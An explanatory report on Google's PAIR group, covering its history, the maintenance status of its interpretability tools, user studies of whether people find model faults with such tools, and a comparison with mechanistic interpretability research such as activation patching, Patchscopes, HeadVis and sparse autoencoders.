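PAIR's place within Google also changed. In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain, where PAIR had started, with its London-based laboratory DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. PAIR had left Brain by then or left soon afterwards. In May 2023 its co-leads, Dixon and Terry, described it as part of the Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology team at Google Research. Stanford HAI's *Meredith Ringel Morris* lists Morris as a former director of People + AI Research in Google's Responsible AI organization, but gives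 no dates.

PAIR seems to have moved to Google DeepMind. The 2024 journal paper on LLM Comparator lists its ten authors' affiliation as Google Research, "now with Google DeepMind", and Wattenberg's profile refers to "Google DeepMind's PAIR".

PAIR's current leadership is unclear. Dixon's Google Research staff page, *Lucas Dixon*, says that he previously co-led it and now directs research at Google DeepMind on open-weight models and models that run on people's own devices. A 2024 conference biography, VL/HCC's *Michael Terry*, describes Terry as co-lead, but it is too old to confirm that he still holds the role.

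PAIR's interests had widened by 2023. Dixon and Terry described its research on how artists write prompts and its contribution to MakerSuite, a Google product for building prototypes with LLMs. They also reported methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, which could identify mislabelled examples. PAIR has since published an interactive essay on Patchscopes, a technique for studying an LLM's internal representations.

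Most of PAIR's recent software is for purposes other than finding faults in models. Tsai, Qian and Behr (2025) released Deliberate Lab, a platform for online experiments on how groups of people and LLMs behave together. The platform fits PAIR's 2017 aim of studying the human side of AI, and PAIR's list of projects shows updates to it as late as March 2026. The list also includes Lumi, which uses AI to help people read research papers.

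### Which tools PAIR still maintains

According to a copy of its GitHub page, PAIR archived the open-source LLM Comparator project on 12 February 2026, about two years after the first paper. The project is now read-only, like Facets, though Google's developer page *LLM Comparator* still described the tool in June 2026. People outside Google can still use the code but shouldn't expect fixes. Google's engineers may still use their internal version.

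LIT is not archived, but it is probably receiving little work. Its latest version is 1.3.1, from 20 December 2024, according to Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), a copy of the package listing that was current in July 2026. A copy of the project's release list also shows 1.3.1 as the latest. The project's main page describes LIT as "under active development by a small team", but the page for LLM Comparator, which is archived, still has the same phrase, so the description is weak evidence of current work.

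The What-If Tool isn't archived either, but it has changed little since 2021, when PAIR released version 1.8.0. Its notebook package, *witwidget*, was at version 1.8.1 in May 2026. When Ecosyste.ms checked the code in October 2024, it had last changed in September. Engineers adopting either tool today should first test it with current versions of other software, and may have to repair it without PAIR's help.

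## Studies of whether people find failures with such tools

PAIR built its tools on the belief that people who can see and manipulate a model's data and predictions will notice failures they would otherwise miss. To test that belief, researchers have to know in advance which failures exist. They could take several models, plant a fault in some of them, and ask a group of engineers which models are faulty and why. Half of the engineers would use the tool and half would work as usual. Researchers would then compare how many faults each half missed and how often each half called a sound model faulty.

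The false alarms are easy to forget. Suppose engineers without the tool flag 50% of the faulty models and 20% of the sound ones, and engineers with it flag 80% and 60%. The tool seems to help, because its users find more faults. But if one model in ten is faulty, 22% of the flags are right without the tool and only 13% with it. Psychologists measure the ability to tell two things apart with

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

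where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. In this example, $d'$ is 0.84 without the tool and 0.59 with it. The tool has made people more suspicious but worse at distinguishing faulty models from sound ones.

### What PAIR's own studies measured

PAIR's most detailed account of testing covers the What-If Tool, which Wexler and colleagues revised over 15 months. They recruited four teams and eight individuals at Google who were already building TensorFlow models. Each participant set up an early version with their own model and data, then explored the model while thinking aloud. Participants then used the tool in their daily work for two to three weeks, and the designers interviewed them afterwards.

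After the public release, the designers held a workshop with five novices who brought their own data, and watched them use the tool. More than 70 people attended a separate public workshop at Harvard, where they worked through demonstrations and asked the team about anything confusing. Both workshops ended with a survey, but Wexler and colleagues give no figures from either.

These studies were a sensible way to design software. In response to testing, the team narrowed the intended audience from journalists and activists to people with some machine-learning experience, and removed the display that rearranged itself whenever a user moved a threshold. Wexler and colleagues call the removal counterintuitive, because designers usually consider it good practice to link a control tightly to a display. If experienced designers misjudged what users would find clear, they could also misjudge what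 helps users find faults.

The studies couldn't settle whether people find failures with such tools. The participants brought their own models, and nobody had a list of the faults in them, so the designers couldn't count how many the participants missed. The studies also had no comparison group. Nobody knows how many bugs like the two from industry other users overlooked.

### An experiment that included the What-If Tool

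At least one experiment outside Google has compared a PAIR tool with another system. *FairSight* (2019) introduces a system for making fairer decisions from ranked lists, and its designers tested it against the What-If Tool. Twenty people, most of them graduate students who knew some machine learning, used both tools in random order. After 25 minutes of tutorials and 15 minutes to explore, their task was to choose loan applicants from a set of 250 without discriminating against women.

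FairSight's designers wrote 15 questions, only nine of which could be answered with the What-If Tool. On those nine, participants were 95% accurate with FairSight and 80% with the What-If Tool. Participants also rated FairSight significantly higher for understandability and usefulness. They rated the What-If Tool fairly well for explaining individual predictions through counterfactuals and partial dependence plots, but less well for comparing several outcomes.

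The result is weak evidence about whether people find failures. An answer counted as correct if the participant pointed to the relevant information on the screen, such as a fairness score of 0.85, which people can do without noticing anything wrong with a model. The questions also followed FairSight's own framework for thinking about fairness, which gave it an advantage, and no participants worked without a tool. Still, about one answer in five was wrong when people with some training looked for information that the What-If Tool could provide.

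No published experiment appears to have compared how well people find planted model faults with and without a PAIR tool. The best evidence on planted faults comes from studies of similar tools made elsewhere.

### Faults planted in the census data

Kaur, Nori and colleagues came closer to the ideal experiment in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often faced at work. They built those problems into the census data that PAIR uses in its demonstrations, then watched 11 other people from the company explore the data and a model trained on it.

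Six of the 11 used InterpretML, a Microsoft package, to examine a generalized additive model, which calculates a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up. Charts of these contributions therefore show exactly what the model does. The other five used SHAP, a Python package that explains a model after training by dividing each prediction among the features.

SHAP's method comes from game theory. Suppose a model's average score is 0.25. Knowing only a person's education would raise it to 0.45, knowing only their marital status would raise it to 0.40, and knowing both would raise it to 0.70. Education adds 0.20 if it is considered first and 0.30 if it is considered second, so SHAP assigns it the average of those two amounts, 0.25. Marital status gets 0.20 by the same reasoning. The two contributions add up to 0.45, the difference between the model's average score and this person's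 score.

Each participant had a printed tutorial on the tool and answered questions about the data and the model. The table shows the problems Kaur and colleagues deliberately introduced and how many participants noticed them.

| Problem | How the researchers built it in | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed the age to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Split federal employees among three names for the same thing | 1 of 11 |
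| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a label and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly hours as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Changes over time | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model from 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems. That average overstates how well they did with the tools, because the last two rows test general judgement, and a careful person could answer both without any tool. The other four problems were in the data, and the 11 participants together noticed them 11 times out of a possible 44, or 25%.

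The scoring was also generous, because participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for wanting more tests. Each question named the affected feature, so someone exploring freely, without a question about age, would probably do worse.

The misplaced ages made predictions jump at exactly age 38, and the charts showed the jump. One participant noticed it but accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another checked the averages, found that they agreed with SHAP, and concluded "All's good!" On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because the tools were public and popular. Two made little use of them because the charts explained less than they had expected.

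The What-If Tool's partial dependence plot might have hidden this fault, as it could hide the dip in capital gains. With ten evenly spaced ages from 17 to 90, the plot would skip from 33 to 41 and miss a jump confined to age 38.

Kaur and colleagues' study shows that people with good tools can see a fault and still explain it away. Nobody worked without a tool, so the study doesn't show whether the tools helped. Eleven people from one company are also too few for a precise detection rate.

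### Confidence in scrambled charts

To test for over-trust in a larger group, Kaur and colleagues surveyed data scientists and kept 197 of 253 responses after removing those with gibberish or repeated text. Respondents saw charts from one of the two tools, chosen at random. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

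People who saw the scrambled charts had less confidence in the model, so they weren't ignoring the content. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, no more likely to mention a suspicion, and no less willing to deploy the model. Across all conditions, about two-thirds of respondents rated the model closer to ready than not.

Few respondents could explain the scores on the charts' axes. When asked what the scores represented, 5.6% gave an accurate description for charts explaining a single prediction, compared with 1.9% for the other two kinds of chart. About half misunderstood the axis completely, and many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers. Describing an axis in one's own words is probably harder than reading a value from it, so these percentages may understate how well people could use the charts. Kaur and colleagues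 say they found it hard to separate a general understanding of the charts from a deeper understanding of the scores.

People using InterpretML read the charts more accurately and with less effort than people using SHAP. Five of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, which makes InterpretML, but they had announced their planned comparisons before analysing the data, which makes selective reporting less likely. In the survey, people with more machine-learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model.

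PAIR's tools use charts similar to those in Kaur and colleagues' survey. Wexler and colleagues found that partial dependence plots and counterfactuals were new to many users of the What-If Tool, and added plenty of documentation to it. Most of Kaur and colleagues' respondents misread the charts despite having a tutorial. But they saw fixed pictures, while a What-If Tool user can edit a record to check a guess. We can't tell from the survey how often people would do this.

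### Novices, experts and the same charts

Experience alone doesn't solve the problem. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 experts and 11 novices use SHAP on passenger records from the Titanic. They classified participants with a test of AI knowledge and confirmed the results in interviews. They had to discard their first round of recruits because most of the high scorers knew much less than expected from their scores and were using generative AI during the sessions.

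After exploring the data and the model, participants answered ten questions about the explanations. The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%. With groups this small, the gap is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Confidence was about 6 out of 7 in both groups.

Novices and experts differed more in how they worked than in their scores. Novices studied every chart closely, returned to it before answering, and treated it as the truth. One misremembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, then judged an individual prediction reasonable because it matched. Experts skimmed the charts, wrote their own code to check them, and often ignored them. Several blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model, and so dismissed signs of a real problem. Only two experts correctly distinguished oddities caused by SHAP from those caused by the data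 or the model.

The experts preferred tables of counterfactuals and partial dependence plots, which are central to PAIR's What-If Tool. Novices called such displays "cluttered" and "noisy" and preferred simple bar charts, though they read the complex ones more accurately by the end of the session. This suggests that the What-If Tool best suits experienced users, who are also the most inclined to stop using a tool.

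Naqvi and colleagues report that the novices' curiosity led them to unusual cases that the experts overlooked. They suggest that mixed teams might combine the two groups' strengths, but they observed people only one at a time. Nobody in the study, including the "experts", was over 30. Because the researchers planted no faults, the study explains how people come to trust or distrust a chart, but not how many failures they find with it.

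### Comparisons that count the bugs

*CheckList* is a method for testing language models without charts. It provides a list of capabilities that a model should have, such as handling negation, names and typing errors, and users write small tests for each. Some tests are simple sentences with an obvious answer. Others change a sentence in a way that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as swapping one person's name for another, or in a way that should move it in a known direction. This resembles editing a record in the What-If Tool, but users make hundreds of edits at a time and state the expected result of each.

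*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) reports an experiment in which 18 people who knew some natural language processing had two hours to test a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked without guidance, six had the list of capabilities, and six had the list plus templates for generating many test sentences. Participants rated the bugs they found from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in use).

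| Group | Tests written | Capabilities tested | Bugs rated 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 5.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| List | 10.2 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

The groups with the list found more than twice as many serious bugs as the group without it. Adding templates raised the average only from 5.5 to 6.2, a difference that could be chance with six people in each group. Most of the benefit came from the list, a short description of where to look that people could use on paper.

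The participants rated the bugs, but another person who hadn't written any of the tests rated them again and reached nearly the same totals. The researchers didn't know how many bugs the model had, so they couldn't count how many the participants missed. They had also designed the method they were testing. Even so, this is the clearest evidence in this area that some form of help leads people to find more failures than they would alone.

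*Beyond Accuracy*, the paper that introduced CheckList, also raises doubt about one of PAIR's own cases. Tenney and colleagues used the Language Interpretability Tool to find 56 film-review sentences containing "not", and their BERT classifier was right about all of them. *Beyond Accuracy* tested a BERT classifier trained on reviews from the same collection. It was right on 91.5% of the validation sentences that contained some form of negation, yet it failed simple negation tests that the researchers wrote. The two classifiers were trained separately, so the first may have been better. But people who inspect only the sentences in a dataset can't find failures on other sentences.

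The researchers also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment-detection product. The team had its own tests for negation and had been fixing customers' bug reports for years. In the session it wrote about 20 tests and found many bugs it hadn't known about. This is stronger evidence than a demonstration on census data, because the product was mature and the team knew it well. But the session had no comparison group, and five hours of concentrated attention with expert help might have turned up bugs whatever the method.

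### Accurate maps that people didn't act on

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes a study that included both faulty models and a sound one, so it can show false alarms as well as misses. In the study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling software that identifies dog breeds. They saw pictures, the model's predictions, and maps of the pixels that supposedly influenced each prediction. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend selling the model.

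One of the faulty models had learned to rely on the picture's background. In a separate test, the researchers trained a model on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto bamboo forests, and it was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them. The maps for that model highlighted the background, which showed that maps can reveal this fault.

The testers saw the signs but didn't act on them consistently. The table gives the median ratings for three kinds of map.

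| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With the first two kinds of map, the typical tester could distinguish the sound model from the one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median rating was 3 for both models. Most testers said that the maps for the model relying on backgrounds didn't highlight what they had expected, but some still recommended selling that model.

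Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels much more firmly, but most gave its predictions as the reason, not the maps. They were right to rely on the predictions, because Adebayo and colleagues found that the map for a mislabelled training picture looked much the same whether or not the model had learned the wrong label. PAIR also found the frog labelled as a cat through a model's predictions.

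These results fit those of Bastings and colleagues, who showed that some salience methods miss planted shortcuts. Here the maps did reveal a planted fault and people still hesitated, so a good explanation method isn't enough by itself. However, the testers had only a fixed set of pictures and couldn't change the background and run the model again, as a user of PAIR's tools would do next.

Other evaluations have only some parts of the ideal experiment. *DeepSeer* (2023) compares a new tool for debugging text models with LIME and asks participants to list the bugs they found. This provides a comparison group, but someone still has to check which reported bugs are real. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) randomly assigned 129 students to one of four displays of a language model's solutions to school math problems. Some solutions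 contained planted errors and others were correct, so the study can count both misses and false alarms. But it tests whether people can check one answer, not whether they can find a pattern of failures across thousands of answers.

The evaluation of *CLEAR* (2025), a tool that uses one language model to summarize another's errors, relied on 12 people's ratings of how useful it was and how much time it saved. Such ratings can be misleading, because participants in Kaur and colleagues' study were confident that they understood charts but missed most of the faults in the data.

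### Letting software pick the failing groups

Some What-If Tool users asked Wexler and colleagues to automate the search for groups of examples on which a model does badly. Slice Finder does this for tabular data. Photographs have no columns to search, so slice-discovery algorithms typically group pictures that the model represents in similar ways and often gets wrong. A person then looks at each group and decides what its pictures have in common.

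Johnson and colleagues tested whether people can make sense of these groups and found that this last step is unreliable. A person's description can fit most of the pictures in a group even though the model does not do badly on all pictures of that kind.

Suppose a model is 90% accurate, and the algorithm displays 20 of its mistakes, of which 15 show a dog on grass. A user who concluded that the model fails on dogs on grass could be wrong. If the dataset contains 400 such pictures and the model is right on 360 of them, its accuracy on them is also 90%. Most of the displayed pictures would then show dogs on grass only because the algorithm selected mistakes and the dataset has many dogs on grass.

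Johnson and colleagues therefore advise against judging an algorithm by how many pictures in a group match a common description. They also found that different people formed different hypotheses from the same group. If engineers looking at the same display suspect different faults, at least some of them are wrong or have noticed only part of the problem.

The remedy is to collect other pictures that fit the description and test the model on them. PAIR's tools make this quick when the data already has a suitable label, because a user can select those pictures and see the model's accuracy on them. Otherwise, somebody has to label the pictures first.

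### Do planted faults undercount?

Wexler and colleagues argue that the What-If Tool let people discover surprising facts about real systems, often systems they had already analysed with other tools. Their best examples are discoveries nobody was looking for, such as the feature that never reached the model and the influence of the officer's identity in the Boston records. Experimenters can plant only faults they have thought of, so experiments may undercount the discoveries that exploration is supposed to produce.

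Another reason to expect an undercount is that most of the people Kaur and colleagues watched didn't know the census data. Their average familiarity was 2 out of 7, so they had to judge each chart without knowing what to expect. The researcher who found the missing feature recognised the flat plots as wrong only because they knew what to expect from the model. Kaur's participants also had just one session, whereas the Google employees who tried the What-If Tool had weeks.

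Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. They found that making sense of a model often involves people in different roles, such as those who build it and those who try to break it, comparing their understanding of it. A study in which one person works alone in a notebook leaves out this collaboration.

These are good reasons not to treat 25% as the detection rate in real work. But experiments can also overestimate that rate. Kaur and colleagues' questions directed people to the faulty features, and an engineer exploring a new model has no such guidance.

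There is also some evidence against the claim about unexpected faults. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) concludes that explanation methods have often helped people confirm a shortcut they already suspected, but seem to work poorly when the shortcut is unexpected. This applies more to salience maps than to scoring slices or plotting every feature, but it is a reason not to assume that a display will reveal every fault in a model.

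Exploration also produces ideas that turn out to be false, and case studies rarely mention them. If an engineer pursues 20 suspicions and one is a real bug, the tool may still be worthwhile, depending on how long the other 19 took to rule out. A team could measure this with little effort by writing down each suspicion as it arises and testing it on new data.

A large company could also test the defenders' claim using real bugs. It could restore old versions of models whose bugs it has since fixed, and give them to engineers who know that kind of data but not those bugs. Half the engineers would use the tool and half would write their own code. If each engineer examined one model, the study would need about 55 people in each group to show, by the usual statistical standards, that the tool raised the detection rate from 25% to 50%. Judging by the number of people at Google who tried LLM Comparator,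 a company of that size could probably find enough participants.

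## How visual inspection differs from mechanistic interpretability

An engineer who uses PAIR's tools to find a fault in a model usually learns which inputs trigger it, but not how the model produces it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for that mechanism by examining and changing the network's internal parts. The two kinds of research have shared an employer, several researchers and some methods, so they differ most in what counts as evidence.

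### From neurons to circuits

When PAIR started in 2017, Chris Olah was leading studies of image-recognition networks elsewhere in Google Brain. Each layer of a network calculates many numbers, called neurons, and his group looked for the pictures that made a given neuron's value, its activation, as large as possible. If these were all pictures of dogs' heads, the neuron was plausibly a dog-head detector. In 2020 Olah and colleagues, by then at OpenAI, extended the idea to circuits. A circuit is a small group of neurons whose connections carry out a recognisable step, such as combining wheel and window detectors into a car detector.

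Olah later moved to Anthropic, and the field turned to language models. Much of the research on these models focuses on attention heads. Each layer of a model like BERT has several heads, each with its own attention weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the move from visualizing heads to intervening on them as a paradigm shift. A picture of the weights shows which tokens a head draws on. To learn whether the prediction depends on that head, a researcher has to switch it off or replace its output.

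In the Persuasion interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks at Northeastern University, reduced the subject to two questions: "what does it know, and what does it use?" A display of activations can help show what a network knows, but finding out what it uses normally takes an intervention.

### Access, audience and cost

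The What-If Tool needs only a function that turns datapoints into predictions, while a mechanistic study needs the model's activations and a way to overwrite them partway through the calculation. Outsiders therefore can't do a mechanistic study of a closed model such as Gemini.

The two approaches also serve different people. PAIR built its tools for people responsible for a particular model, who want to know whether it fails on the data they care about. Mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly write for each other, and they can choose a model because its weights are public and pick a question because they think they can answer it.

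Visual inspection takes much less work than mechanistic interpretability. Testing ten edits to a census record takes ten predictions, and the same procedure works unchanged on another model. Researchers who find a circuit in one network have to search for it again in a second network, because head 4 in layer 5 of the first has no particular relation to the head in the same position in the second.

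### One question, asked both ways

The Language Interpretability Tool's designers found that a BERT sentiment classifier correctly classified all 56 film-review sentences containing "not". An engineer could investigate why by adding "not" to many phrases, or removing it, and watching how the sentiment score changes. If the classifier handles negation properly, "not" should lower the score of a positive phrase and raise the score of a negative one, so "not bad" should score higher than "bad".

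*Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2023) reports a test of this kind on very small networks. A negation word lowered the score of positive adjectives, as it should, but did not seem to reverse the score of negative ones. The researchers also took 65 short phrases beginning with "not", "never" or "hardly" from the same collection of film reviews and deleted the negation word. The score rose every time, so "not" in effect worked as another unfavourable word. Since 48 of the 65 phrases were negative, a model that called all of them negative would be right 74% of the time.

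If the BERT classifier passes this test, the engineer still has to try other phrasings, such as "far from good" or a "not" ten words before the adjective, to learn whether it handles those correctly.

The engineer can investigate the question inside the model with activation patching. This requires two texts of the same length that differ in one word, such as the review sentence "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" and a copy with "just" in place of "not". The engineer runs the model on the "just" version and saves all its activations, then runs it on the "not" version and overwrites the activation at one layer and token with the saved one. If the prediction moves towards positive, that activation was carrying some of the effect of "not". Repeating this at every layer and token maps where the effect travels.

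The usual measure is the difference between the model's scores for two answers. Suppose "positive" scores 4 points more than "negative" on the "just" version and 4 points less on the "not" version. If patching one head's output moves the difference from −4 to 2, the head accounts for 6 of the 8 points, or 75%. Heads can overlap, so their shares need not add up to 100%.

*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) applied activation patching to an early OpenAI language model. The effect was strongest around layers four and five and came mostly from a handful of attention heads. Replacing those heads' activations with their activations from the sentence without the negation made the model less sensitive to negation.

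In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, in GPT-2 and the Pythia family of models, a single direction in a model's activations captures most of the difference between positive and negative text. One way they found this direction was to subtract the average activations for negative adjectives from those for positive adjectives. The Embedding Projector's custom axis uses the same subtraction. But the projector only plots points along its axis, whereas Tigges and colleagues shifted the model's activations along theirs to see how the output changed.

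If $a$ is the activation for one text, $b$ is the activation for another, and $u$ is the sentiment direction, scaled to length one, the patched activation is

$$a' = a + \big((b-a)\cdot u\big)\,u.$$

For example, let $u$ be (0.6, 0.8) and $a$ be (−2, −1), which gives a sentiment of $a\cdot u = -2$. If the other text's sentiment is 3, the formula adds $5u$ and gives (1, 3), whose sentiment is also 3. The part of $a$ at right angles to $u$ does not change, so any change in the prediction must come from the sentiment direction.

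They tried this on 460 pairs of film-review phrases that a Pythia model had classified correctly. With the simple subtraction, swapping the sentiment between the two phrases reversed the prediction 17% of the time. A direction they trained specifically to change the output reversed it 54% of the time, and a random direction did so less than 1% of the time. These results are from the best layer, so they slightly overstate the effect, but the gap from the random direction is too large to be chance.

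Tigges and colleagues used 27 examples of negation, including "You never fail". At GPT-2's first layer, the activation for a word like "fail" or "doubt" lay on the negative side. By the tenth layer, it had crossed to the positive side in 24 of the 27 cases when they measured it with the simple subtraction. The very small networks did not do this for negated negative words. In this part of the study, they observed the model without intervening on it, and they left the search for the parts that do the flipping to later work.

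### A right answer that later layers override

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, looked for those parts in larger models, using facts instead of sentiment. They gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", made from 162 questions in four wordings, and compared the scores for two answers, such as "mammal" and "frog". The models preferred the right answer 92% to 97% of the time without "not" in the prompt, but only 45% to 58% of the time with it, which is close to chance.

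Adding "not" nevertheless moved the models' scores in the right direction on 95% to 98% of the questions. For example, if "frog" scores 3 points more than "mammal" without "not" and 1 point more with it, the model still prefers the wrong answer, but "not" has had an effect. An outsider could calculate these percentages from the output scores alone, but they don't show what cancels the effect.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention heads in the later layers were causing the models' errors on negated prompts. They restricted those heads so that each token could draw only on itself and on a marker at the start of the text, which stops the heads from moving information between words. Accuracy rose to between 64% and 69%. About a third of the answers were still wrong, and the gain is a little overstated because the researchers picked the best starting layer for each model after seeing the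 results. But switching parts off can't give a model an ability it lacks, so the improvement is good evidence that the later heads were overriding a better answer from earlier layers.

They also tested two explanations of how the earlier layers work. In the first, the model collects everything related to "animal" and then suppresses the amphibians. In the second, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes mammals directly. Both would produce "mammal", so editing the prompt is a poor way to distinguish them. Experiments on two of the models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, found signs of both, but the second was more important. Attention first carries "not" to the position of the negated word, and heads in the middle layers then pass the combined meaning to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its next word.

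Someone deciding whether to use a sentiment classifier will get a more useful answer sooner from the edits. The internal account becomes useful once the edits have exposed a failure. A list of wrong answers would suggest training the model on more sentences with "not", whereas Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggests weakening something the model already does. However, their detailed account covers only two models and one form of prompt, and neither they nor Tigges and colleagues examined the BERT classifier that got all 56 sentences right.

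### PAIR's work inside models

PAIR's founders had also been studying the internals of models. In the Google Brain paper *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), Coenen, Reif and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, studied how BERT represents the different meanings of a word. They retrieved 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a word such as "die", took BERT's activation for that word in each sentence, and plotted the activations with UMAP. The plot had separate clusters for three meanings of "die". Within one cluster, the points were roughly ordered by how many people had died.

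A UMAP picture can mislead, so the researchers also measured how well BERT's activations separate word meanings. They averaged the activations for each known meaning and assigned new examples to the nearest average. This method scored 71.1 out of 100 on a standard test, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common meaning. As in the founders' work on Wikipedia, the researchers saw a pattern first and measured it afterwards.

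Been Kim, one of Coenen's co-authors, had also led the development of concept activation vectors. This method uses examples of a concept, such as striped objects, to find a direction in a network's activations, then measures how much a small step in that direction changes the prediction.

Two years later the same circle of researchers published a warning about this kind of work, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). They ran sentences through BERT and listed the ones that activated a chosen neuron most strongly, much as Olah's group had done with pictures. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences differed by dataset. In a collection of Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described dated historical events, and in a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of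 pockets and briefcases. Someone who saw only the Quora results would probably conclude that the neuron detects questions about songs.

Two people examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 14% of the random sets. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's activations, which would not be expected to mean anything.

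Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the farthest sentences differ from one dataset to the next. The patterns in the sentences were real, but most reflected the dataset rather than the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing any such interpretation on several datasets. PAIR's other tools need the same precaution, since a slice or a nearest counterfactual also depends on the data the user loaded.

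*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) used activation patching for a different purpose, to have a model put its own activations into words. Dixon, then one of PAIR's leaders, was a co-author, and the code is on PAIR's website. The method takes the activation for a word in one prompt and inserts it in place of X in a second prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", which the model then continues. Because the second prompt contains nothing else from the first, whatever the model writes about the word must come from the inserted activation or the model's general knowledge.

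Patchscopes was used to follow how a language model processes names from layer to layer. For the last word of "Alexander the Great", activations from early layers produced text about Great Britain, later ones produced text about the Great Depression, and still later ones produced a description of Alexander. Patching also corrected mistakes on questions that take two steps of factual reasoning, raising accuracy to 50%, compared with 20% for ordinary answers and 36% when the model wrote out its reasoning first.

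A fluent description is easy to over-interpret because the layers after the insertion can add facts that the inserted activation does not contain. Ghandeharioun and colleagues claim only that later computation can extract the information from the activation, not that the activation contains all of it.

Adam Pearce worked on all three of these Google papers. In 2025 he was at Anthropic, where he and Olah contributed to Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues' *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), which presents a method for explaining why an attention head links particular tokens.

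### HeadVis

Mechanistic interpretability researchers also rely heavily on visual inspection. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built for exploring attention heads. The tool plots all the heads in a model, and a researcher who picks one sees passages from a broad collection of text, along with the tokens that the head links. It works much like PAIR's tools, except that it displays parts of the model instead of datapoints.

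Anthropic's earlier research identified a head that helps a model keep track of how long a line of text is. Luger and colleagues examined it in HeadVis and found that it also does two unrelated things. It links the pieces of long words that the model splits, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the pieces of years such as 1776, which the model reads as "1" and "776". They write that a head's behaviour on the full range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Zhou and colleagues found their negation heads using a few hundred prompts of one form, so those heads may well do other things too.

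The display wasn't enough to determine what the head does with years. When Luger and colleagues changed only the year in a fixed sentence, the head responded strongly only to years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they hadn't noticed in any of the passages.

Another head took more work to interpret. The passages suggested that it dealt with places, and a few sentences that the team typed in suggested that it links a place to whatever doesn't belong there. They then generated 185 sentences, each placing five cities in one country, though one was elsewhere. In 98% of these, the head linked the country's name more strongly to the foreign city than to any of the others. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head also linked "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", with a weight of 0.87. When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. An earlier head had attached information about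 Zambia to that "a", which nobody could have seen from the words.

As in the What-If Tool, Luger and colleagues edited an input and ran the model again, but they watched an internal number. They acknowledged that many of the head's passages still didn't clearly fit the pattern.

Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model internals, now offers HeadVis for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. But Anthropic's open-source release lacks the feature that the HeadVis team used for most of its testing, which let the team type in its own sentences.

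### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler method

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers have looked for better units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a long list of directions, called latents, and rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$x \approx \sum_i \alpha_i f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is a latent and nearly all the amounts $\alpha_i$ are zero. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one idea, so that a person can read off what the model is representing.

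In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported a test of whether the latents are useful. The task was to detect requests for harmful help, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round a model's refusals). They compared the latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one weight for each number in the activation. They trained both on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some test prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating it in capital letters.

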